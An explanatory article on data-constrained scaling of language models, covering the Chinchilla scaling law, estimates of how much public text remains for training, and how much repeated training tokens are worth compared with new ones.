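# Data-constrained scaling: repeated training data and the returns to compute

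## What does it mean for training to be limited by data?

Data-constrained scaling is the study of how language models improve when developers have more and more computing power for training but no new text to train on. A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. From about 2020, developers improved these models mainly by making them larger, and from 2022 they also trained them for longer, which takes a great deal of new text. A developer without new text can still use more computing power, for instance by training the model on the same text a second time. It is hard to tell how much that helps from the formulas developers have used to decide how to use computing power, because those formulas come from experiments on text that was new to the model.

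### The quantities involved

Before training, the developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

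The loss is the score for these predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. Researchers mostly want to know the held-out loss, which they measure on text kept out of training, because a model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising peculiarities that don't help it predict other text. When this happens, called overfitting, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss flattens and then rises.

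An epoch is one full pass over the training text. When a model trains for more than one epoch, unique tokens have to be counted separately from processed tokens. Our World in Data (2025) gives the example of a learner who studies 100 bird photographs and has 100 training examples, however often they review them. Likewise, a second epoch doubles the number of tokens the model has processed but leaves the number of unique tokens unchanged.

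Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. To predict each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, so training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, whether the token is new or repeated. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate, which was later found to be within about 10% of a fuller count for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

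| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N | Model size | Number of parameters |
| U | Unique tokens | Tokens in the training corpus, each counted once |
| K | Epochs | Number of passes over the corpus |
| D | Training tokens | All tokens processed, repeats included: D = K × U |
| C | Training compute | FLOP spent on training: C ≈ 6ND |

Some researchers count only the repeats. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), for example, R equals K − 1.

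### The Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow. They advised developers to put most new compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers roughly followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

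The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the adjustments to the parameters shrink as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the run and summed up their results in a formula that people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

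$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because even a perfect predictor can rarely be certain of the next word. A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model being too small to represent all the patterns in language, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on too few tokens, and it shrinks as D grows. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three terms as what nobody could learn, what the model was too small to learn, and what it could not learn from the limited data.

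The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to finished training runs, and the first published set was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from a chart and repeated the fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

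These values explain why Gopher did worse than Chinchilla, which used about the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as many tokens. The losses below are calculated from the corrected formula, not measured.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
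| Model-size cost, A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data cost, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's short training raises its loss more than its size lowers it. Most of the loss is the part that no model can remove, and Chinchilla's advantage of 0.03 cuts the remainder by about 14%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Some of this gain may not come from the better split, since Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

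The split of a compute budget that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. For a fixed C, any increase in N has to come out of D. The best point is where a one per cent larger model lowers the model-size cost by exactly as much as the one per cent loss of tokens raises the data cost:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combined with C ≈ 6ND, this makes the best N grow as C to the power β/(α + β) and the best D as C to the power α/(α + β). Since α and β are nearly equal, both powers are close to one half. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about three times larger and trains on about three times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, stays at about 20. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21 trillion for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

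This rule of thumb has held up fairly well. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. With the corrected constants, all three methods give about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 under every interpretation. It is still an empirical figure for particular data and models, and Lovelace and colleagues point out that it varies between scaling studies.

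### Why developers train on more tokens than that

The compute-optimal split gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model takes less compute to run for as long as it is in service. A developer can make up for the smaller size by training the model for longer.

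Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the quality of the model and minimised the total compute for training and running it. They calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, could use 17% less compute in total by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. With heavier use, the best choice is smaller still relative to the compute-optimal model. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text minimises total compute. The percentages are rough because they used the originally published constants, but the shift towards smaller models trained on more text follows simply from counting the compute needed to run the model.

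Developers have moved in the same direction in practice. The figures below for GPT-3 and Gopher are calculated from the model sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list, and the rest come from a table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

| Model | Year | N | D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
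| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 22 tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted, and 400 if only the active ones are. In C ≈ 6ND, N is the active count.

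Such long training is usually called overtraining, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though it is deliberate and does not make the model worse. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters without repeating any text. Loss was still falling for the smallest at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and it showed no plateau for the larger ones, which they trained to at most 1,000. Loss fell more slowly, though, than a curve fitted to ordinary runs would predict. At a given compute budget, halving the model's size doubles the number of tokens of text required.

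### Compute-limited and data-limited training

In the Chinchilla law, D measures both the amount of training and the amount of unique text in it. These are equal in a single epoch, where K = 1 and D = U. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the data term for that case, and they report that all their scaling runs used less than one epoch of data. They also measured loss on the training text, which is a fair substitute for held-out loss only while every token is new to the model. Using D = 2U for a two-epoch run counts the whole second pass as new text, and experiments are needed to determine whether repeated tokens are worth that much.

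Training is compute-limited when there is more usable text than the compute budget can use. Extra compute then goes toward both a larger model and more new tokens, and the Chinchilla law describes the result. Training is data-limited when the number of unique tokens, U, is fixed and the developer has more compute than one compute-optimal pass over the corpus requires. Then C ≈ 6 × N × K × U, and extra compute can go only toward a larger model (N), more epochs (K), or a different training method that does more work on each token.

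The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough estimate of how much compute a developer can use before data becomes the limit. At that ratio, a single pass over U tokens calls for a model with U/20 parameters and takes about 0.3 × U² FLOP, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A developer who prefers 200 tokens per parameter reaches that limit with a tenth of the compute, which is close to what Meta used to train Llama 3-70B.

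Suppose a developer had 100 times Chinchilla's compute. With plenty of new text, the best use of it would be to train a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens, and the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.886. If the corpus stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and the developer made only one pass, all the extra compute would have to go into making the model 100 times larger, and the predicted loss would be 1.909. Even an infinitely large model would only reach 1.892. The formula probably underestimates the loss of the model that is 100 times larger, which would have only 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because some had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute, and they could not tell why.

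Whether a developer is limited by data depends on the kind of text as well as the compute budget. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian each have roughly 100 million tokens of usable web text after filtering. The compute-optimal model for a corpus of that size has about 7 million parameters, so almost any serious model trained on one of these languages alone is limited by data. For English, the question is how long the supply of text will last.

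Kaplan and colleagues had studied this problem in 2020 by training models of different sizes on subsets of their corpus, stopping each run when the held-out loss no longer fell. The full corpus held about 22 billion tokens and the smallest subset about 20 million. Larger models kept doing better on the full corpus, but on a small subset the extra parameters stopped helping and the models began to overfit. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much unique text to avoid a penalty from limited data, and that their full corpus was enough for models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They had not tuned their safeguards against overfitting for each model and dataset size, so better training might have required less text.

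For a few years this mattered little in practice, because 300 billion tokens were not hard to find. Most large models up to about 2022 made roughly one pass over their text, according to Muennighoff and colleagues, and some researchers advised against any reuse. One pass was an average across sources. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times but on only 13% of its computer code. The main exception to single-pass training was Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientific text that Meta trained for 4.25 epochs in 2022. Its loss on held-out text fell throughout training. But its developers did not train a second model on the same number of new tokens, so we can't tell from this run how much worse repeated tokens were than new ones.

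## How much text is there, and are developers running out?

Nobody has a full copy of the web, so researchers have to estimate how much text it holds. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

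The 300 trillion figure is an adjusted estimate, not a count of the text on the web. The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, discounted low-quality text and then scaled up the remainder to allow for several epochs of training. Multiplying 300 trillion by a number of epochs therefore counts the repetition twice.

### From web pages to usable tokens

Villalobos and colleagues started with Google's search index because they thought most pages that no search engine lists would fail a developer's quality filters. To estimate how many pages the index holds, they picked 100 words, measured how common each one is in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, but the estimates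 varied widely across the 100 words, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

The estimate of page length comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages and the source of most open training corpora. An average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Varying every input over its plausible range gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion.

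The researchers then made two adjustments. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, based on other teams' experiments training models on filtered web text. They also adjusted for repetition, using results from Muennighoff and colleagues which implied that training for many epochs can make a corpus worth 3 to 15 times its size in new text. They lowered the upper end to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of epochs.

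With middle values of 20% for filtering and 4 for repetition, the 510 trillion tokens fall to about 100 trillion after filtering and rise to about 400 trillion with repetition. This is somewhat above the published 300 trillion but well within the interval. The 300 trillion is therefore effective data, meaning the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. Dividing it by 3 to 5 gives 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens (U), which is the better number to compare with the size of a developer's corpus.

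The quality adjustment is the least certain step because researchers have no standard measure of quality. The group's 2022 forecast, that high-quality text would run out by 2024, went wrong at this step. The group had assumed such text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources like books and scientific papers, totaling about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that a model can train for several epochs without much harm, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. These findings moved the predicted date by about four years, and a similar discovery could move it again.

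In April 2024, Stanford's annual AI Index still included the old forecast that the largest models could run out of new text within the year, even though the method behind it had been replaced. The study's leader told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that he didn't expect companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

### When demand catches up

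To forecast when developers would run out of text, Villalobos and colleagues projected how much the largest training runs would use. In about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and by 2024 the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. They averaged this trend with a second projection, based on expected compute and an assumed 20 tokens per parameter, and got a median date of 2028. The growth trend alone gives a similar date, since 10 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year reaches about 330 trillion in four years.

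With growth this fast, even large errors in the estimated stock of text change the date only modestly. Ten times as much text would last about 2.6 years longer. Developers' training choices matter about as much. If they use five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the median date moves earlier, to 2027, and at a hundred times it moves to 2025. Llama 3-70B used about ten times the compute-optimal number.

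In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* kept the estimated stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens but put dataset growth at 2.7-fold a year. It said developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027, at the early end of the 2024 forecast. It also predicted that they would not run out of data altogether by 2030, because they could turn to images, video and synthetic data.

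The supply of text grows far more slowly than the compute that developers spend on pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. Other estimates differ in detail but show a gap about as wide.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
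|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.03× | Kim and colleagues |
| Text on the indexed web | 1.0–1.1× | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Language-model datasets, 2010–2024 | 2.4× | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Datasets of frontier language models | 2.7× | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining compute | 4× | Kim and colleagues |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5× (4–6×) | Epoch AI |

At the rates Kim and colleagues cite, compute grows about 1,000-fold in five years, while the amount of text grows about 16%. Under the Chinchilla law, that much more compute calls for about 32 times more text, which means doubling the corpus every year.

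The growth rate of web text is a rough guess. Villalobos and colleagues found that the size of Google's index had shown no clear upward trend in a decade, even though people keep writing new pages. Old pages may be disappearing almost as fast (estimates of the share of links that break each year run from 2% to 16%), or Google may be deliberately limiting the index. The researchers settled on growth of between 0% and 10% a year. The forecast hardly depends on this rate, because growth of 20% instead of 10% for ten years would add only about as much text as one more year of growing demand uses up.

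Common Crawl's records are also consistent with slow growth, though they show only what a crawler fetches rather than everything that exists. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, report that each monthly crawl covers 2 to 3 billion addresses, but that each additional crawl adds fewer new ones to the total because many are repeat visits. In their model, the number of new addresses per crawl eventually levels off at a steady rate, as new pages replace dead ones.

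AI also writes or edits a growing share of new text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained text that an AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. If this continues and the number of pages grows by 3% a year, the number of pages without any AI text will fall by about 8% a year. Common Crawl's archives still hold the older human text, but the small annual addition to it may have vanished, at least on the open web. Some of the affected pages are human writing with light AI editing, though, and the detectors don't measure how useful a page is for training.

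### How much text developers have used

Epoch AI keeps a list of dataset sizes that ends in August 2025. These are some of the large models from that year:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training dataset (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-TurboS | Tencent | March 2025 | 16 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 13 trillion |
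| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens are only 12% of the headline figure of 300 trillion, but they would be 36% to 60% of the 60 to 100 trillion usable unique tokens if they were all distinct and human-written. The total alone doesn't show whether they were, because it doesn't separate new text from repeated or synthetic text. Llama 4 also handles images, so its 30 trillion tokens may not all be text.

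Epoch AI's list also mixes figures from developers with Epoch's own estimates and doesn't mark which is which. It gives 23 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, though the two models came out on the same day, and the second figure would exceed the whole usable stock of unique text. Some entries also seem to be in words rather than tokens. DBRX, a 2024 model from Databricks, is listed at 9 trillion, while Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens.

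Developers of closed models often don't report how much text they trained on. OpenAI didn't for GPT-4, and Google didn't for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for each from an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same compute would imply about 41 trillion. Outsiders therefore can't tell within a factor of three how much text such a model used, let alone how much of it was unique. The period in which Epoch AI expected the stock of text to run out has begun, but public records are too sparse to show whether developers have exhausted it.

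### Where text runs short first

Strict quality standards leave a developer with much less text than the total. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, researchers filtered Common Crawl down to 20% of its original size, then got the best results by discarding half of what remained. Putting that half back seemed to help no more than repeating the half they kept. A tenth of Common Crawl is about 13 trillion tokens, which is less than Meta used for Llama 3-70B. Only about 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English.

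The supply is even smaller for developers who, for legal reasons, use only public-domain and openly licensed text. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of such text with about 2 trillion tokens, only 73 billion of them from the open web. Qwen3's dataset is 18 times as large as the whole collection.

Text on some subjects is scarce under any rules. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a filtered collection of mathematical web text that Kim and colleagues used in their experiments, has 73 billion tokens, equal to 0.2% of Qwen3's total. It doesn't include all the mathematics online, but a developer who wants a model to be good at mathematics will probably have to repeat such text long before general web text runs out. With code, the shortage depends on the programming language. Epoch AI points out that models do worse in languages with less public code, presumably for lack of training data. Small human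 languages such as Basque and Slovenian are the extreme case.

Websites can also ask crawlers to stay away. So far this seems to cost developers few tokens overall, but the losses are concentrated in specialist sources. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a study of what developers lose by honouring such requests, lists some of the most prominent blocked sites:

| Type of site | Examples | Tokens lost |
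|---|---|---|
| News | BBC, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* | about 1 billion |
| Medicine | WebMD, BioMed Central, Healthline | about 10 billion |
| Mathematics and science | Stack Exchange, MathWorks, Elsevier | about 1.4 billion |

Together that is around 12 billion tokens, less than 1% of a corpus of several trillion. Other web pages repeat much of what a newspaper reports, but a medical publisher's articles are probably harder to replace. On one benchmark, models trained without the blocked pages did worse, but the gap shrank as training went on. These counts leave out smaller sites and don't measure how quickly blocking is spreading, so the loss could be larger by now.

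### The argument over whether data have run out

Some prominent people in the industry have said that the shortage has already arrived. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the supply of data had peaked. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said in January 2025 that it was already exhausted. Neither published token counts that would let others check these claims.

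They may well have been right about the text that matters most to a leading developer. A developer that has already trained on the best tenth of Common Crawl, plus the available books, papers and code, can't find another supply of the same size and quality. It could truthfully say that the data had run out even with an estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of effective data, because most of that stock consists of lower-quality pages and repeated passes.

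The strongest argument that developers are not running out of text is that they have not yet collected all the public text. Common Crawl used to cut off every file at 1 MiB, which removed little text from web pages but a lot from long PDFs. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) found that in one large PDF collection, the 23% of documents that Common Crawl had cut short held 63% of the text. Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 MiB in March 2025, but that would still cut short documents holding 30% of the collection's text. The truncated files already included part of the text in these documents. The missing text could be better training material than the average web page, because long PDFs include many reports and books.

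Private text is a far larger reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because users wrote it without expecting a company to train on it, competing firms each control a part, and much of it is small talk. They calculate that even if one developer got all of it, the shortage would be delayed by only about a year and a half.

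Developers can also pay for text. PBS (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure more of it, and licensing deals with publishers are one way to get it. Commissioning new writing on the scale of the web is much less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of expert material that the web lacks.

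Epoch AI's publications disagree about how much images and video would add. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put the world's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, and concluded that including them would not make much difference. A year later, Epoch AI suggested that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. Much of the disagreement could come from how images and video are converted into tokens. The 2024 estimate counted each image, and each second of video, as 30 tokens, a compromise between one estimate of about three tokens' worth of information and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use. Nobody has shown how much text an image or a second of video can replace in teaching a model what it now learns from text. With datasets growing 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the stock would delay running out by a little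 over two years.

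## How much is a repeated token worth?

A repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one for the first few epochs, but its value falls to almost nothing after enough epochs. Suppose a model trains for four epochs on 10 billion tokens and reaches the same held-out loss as it would have after one epoch on 34 billion new tokens. Its effective data, D′, is then 34 billion tokens, so the four epochs are worth 3.4 epochs of new data. The 30 billion repeated tokens were worth 24 billion new ones, an average of 0.8 new tokens each.

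### The four-epoch test

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments on this question. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. Their text came from C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. They always repeated the whole corpus, reshuffled it after each epoch, and made every smaller corpus a subset of the larger ones, so that runs with different amounts of text differed as little as possible in content.

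The most direct evidence comes from three sets of runs, with models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters. Within each set, every model had the same size and processed the same number of tokens, about 20 per parameter. Only the number of unique tokens varied, from a single epoch of all-new text to a small corpus repeated 44 times. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

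The 0.5% increase in loss understates the penalty, because most of the loss is irreducible, meaning that no model can remove it. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a Chinchilla law to C4. With their constants, training on about 148 billion new tokens instead of 178 billion would raise the loss by the same 0.5%. By this calculation, the four epochs were worth about as much as 3.3 epochs of new data, and the average repeated token was worth a little under 0.8 of a new one. These estimates rest on one pair of runs, so the second digit means little.

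The team also tested the models on 19 language tasks. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| 4.2 billion parameters | 22.1 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 8.7 billion parameters | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 |

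No model did clearly worse after four epochs than after one, and all of them did much worse after 44. The scores in between are less certain, especially for the largest size, where each score comes from one model rather than an average over five, as it does for the two smaller sizes. The largest model seems to lose 3.3 points between four and seven epochs, but about two of those points come from one task with only 56 questions. The loss curves followed the same pattern when the team repeated the experiment on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web text.

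### A formula for effective data

To predict the value of any number of epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each further pass over a token loses a fixed share, δ, of the value of the pass before it. If the first pass is worth 1, the second is worth 1 − δ, the third (1 − δ)², and so on. Adding up K passes over U unique tokens gives

$$D' = U\left[1 + (1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 + \dots + (1-\delta)^{K-1}\right]$$

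However many terms the sum has, the repeats can never add more than (1 − δ)/δ fresh passes. This ceiling is the repetition constant, R*. When δ is small, (1 − δ) raised to the power K − 1 is close to e^(−(K−1)/R*), and the sum becomes

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The team then replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla law. They applied a similar discount to parameters beyond the number that is compute-optimal for U unique tokens, since a very large model can't learn much more from a small corpus than a medium-sized model can.

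They fitted the formula to 182 runs and got an R* of 15.4, which means that each repeat loses about 6% of the value of the one before. Rounding R* to 15 gives these values:

| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes | Value of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

Sixteen epochs on 1 trillion tokens would be worth 10.5 trillion new tokens, and another 24 epochs would add only 4.4 trillion. No number of epochs could make the corpus worth more than 16 trillion.

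The formula explained 78% of the variation in loss across the 182 runs, compared with only 14% when repeated tokens were treated as new. But the exact value of R* is much less certain than the table suggests, because other versions of the formula that the team fitted gave very different constants. The values below, in fresh passes, are calculated from their fits.

| Version | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling | Variation explained |
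|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 | 78% |
| Exact sum, without the approximation | 95 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 | 81% |
| No discount on excess parameters | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 74% |

The exact sum fits slightly better than the published formula, but in that fit a repeat loses only 1% of its value instead of 6%, and excess parameters are discounted much more heavily to compensate. The 182 runs evidently can't separate the two effects well. Muennighoff and colleagues preferred the published version because it is simpler and easier to interpret. That is reasonable for a rule of thumb, but it doesn't make 15 a measured constant. In all three versions, four epochs are worth roughly three to four fresh passes, but their estimates for 16 epochs differ by a factor of almost four.

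The formula also can't describe a model that gets worse with more repetition, because D′ never falls as K grows. Before fitting the formula, the team removed most runs in which this happened. For runs of 44 epochs whose loss had started to rise, the formula predicted far too low a loss.

### Reading the value off measured curves

Training the comparison models instead of using the formula avoids these problems. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, did this with 175 runs on web text, covering every combination of five model sizes (23 million to 361 million parameters), seven training lengths (5 to 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats) and five numbers of epochs (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). They also trained some shorter one-epoch models to measure the curve of loss against new tokens for each size.

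Each run on repeated data had two baselines. The first is the same model after one epoch on the same unique tokens, which took less compute. A developer who has no more text can use this comparison to decide whether to keep training. The second is the same model after one epoch on D new tokens, which took the same compute. This comparison measures how much is lost by repeating text when new text was available. A run can look good against the first baseline and poor against the second, and some of the disagreement in earlier work arose because researchers used different baselines.

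To get the value of a repeated token, Chai and Xiong looked up how many new tokens would have given the repeated run's loss. In the notation used here, this is D′, and the average value is

$$\text{value} = \frac{D' - U}{D - U}$$

In a separate run, a model with 59 million parameters trained for two epochs on 25 billion unique tokens. Its loss matched that of a model trained on 46.2 billion new tokens. The 25 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth 21.2 billion new ones, or 0.85 each. This figure is quite uncertain. A model of that size gains so little from new text after 46 billion tokens that raising or lowering the measured loss by 0.2% would change the value to 0.63 or 1.12.

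Across the grid, a token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. (Values above 1 are probably measurement error.) Later epochs lost value at a rate that depended on how long the model trained relative to its size. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell from about 0.9 with two epochs to zero or below with eight. At 300 tokens per parameter, it fell only to about 0.65.

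Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a new one. Their measurements follow

$$K_{\text{critical}} \approx 2.7 \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

This gives about 4 epochs at 5 tokens per parameter, 8 at 100 and 11 at 300. At 20 tokens per parameter it gives 5.5, slightly more than the 4 to 5.3 they measured for training lengths up to that ratio. Model size hardly mattered for a given D/N. If the critical count is ten, those ten epochs are worth 5.5 passes over fresh data, one for the first epoch and an average of half for each of the other nine. Since half is the average, the last epoch is already worth less than that.

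The critical count rises with D/N because, as the model gets more unique text per parameter, the penalty for repetition shrinks faster than the benefit of new text does. A model trained at high D/N therefore loses less when its developer substitutes repeated text for new text.

These results are considerably less favourable to repetition than the earlier formula. With R* = 15, the average repeated token would not fall to half value until about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong found a critical count of about five at 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio used in the three sets of runs by Muennighoff and colleagues. Part of the gap probably comes from the formula, which fits poorly at high epoch counts, and some may come from the optimiser. Chai and Xiong used Muon, which is newer than the more common AdamW. When they compared the two on a 59-million-parameter model, replacing new text with four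 epochs of a smaller corpus raised the loss by 1.0% with Muon and by 0.4% with AdamW. The AdamW figure is close to the 0.5% from the four-epoch test. Muon still gave the lower loss with both new and repeated text, so this isn't a reason to avoid it.

### Does the value rise or fall with tokens per parameter?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, report the opposite trend. They found that a repeated token is worth less when the model has more tokens per parameter or is larger. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, which took more than 250,000 hours on H100 chips.

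They kept the effective-data formula but let R* vary with model size and with the number of unique tokens per parameter (U/N). At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* in their central fit is about 19 for the smallest model and about 4 for the largest. They recommend stopping when repetition has provided 90% of its maximum benefit. Extrapolating to larger models, they conclude that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that the number should be lower for larger models or larger corpora.

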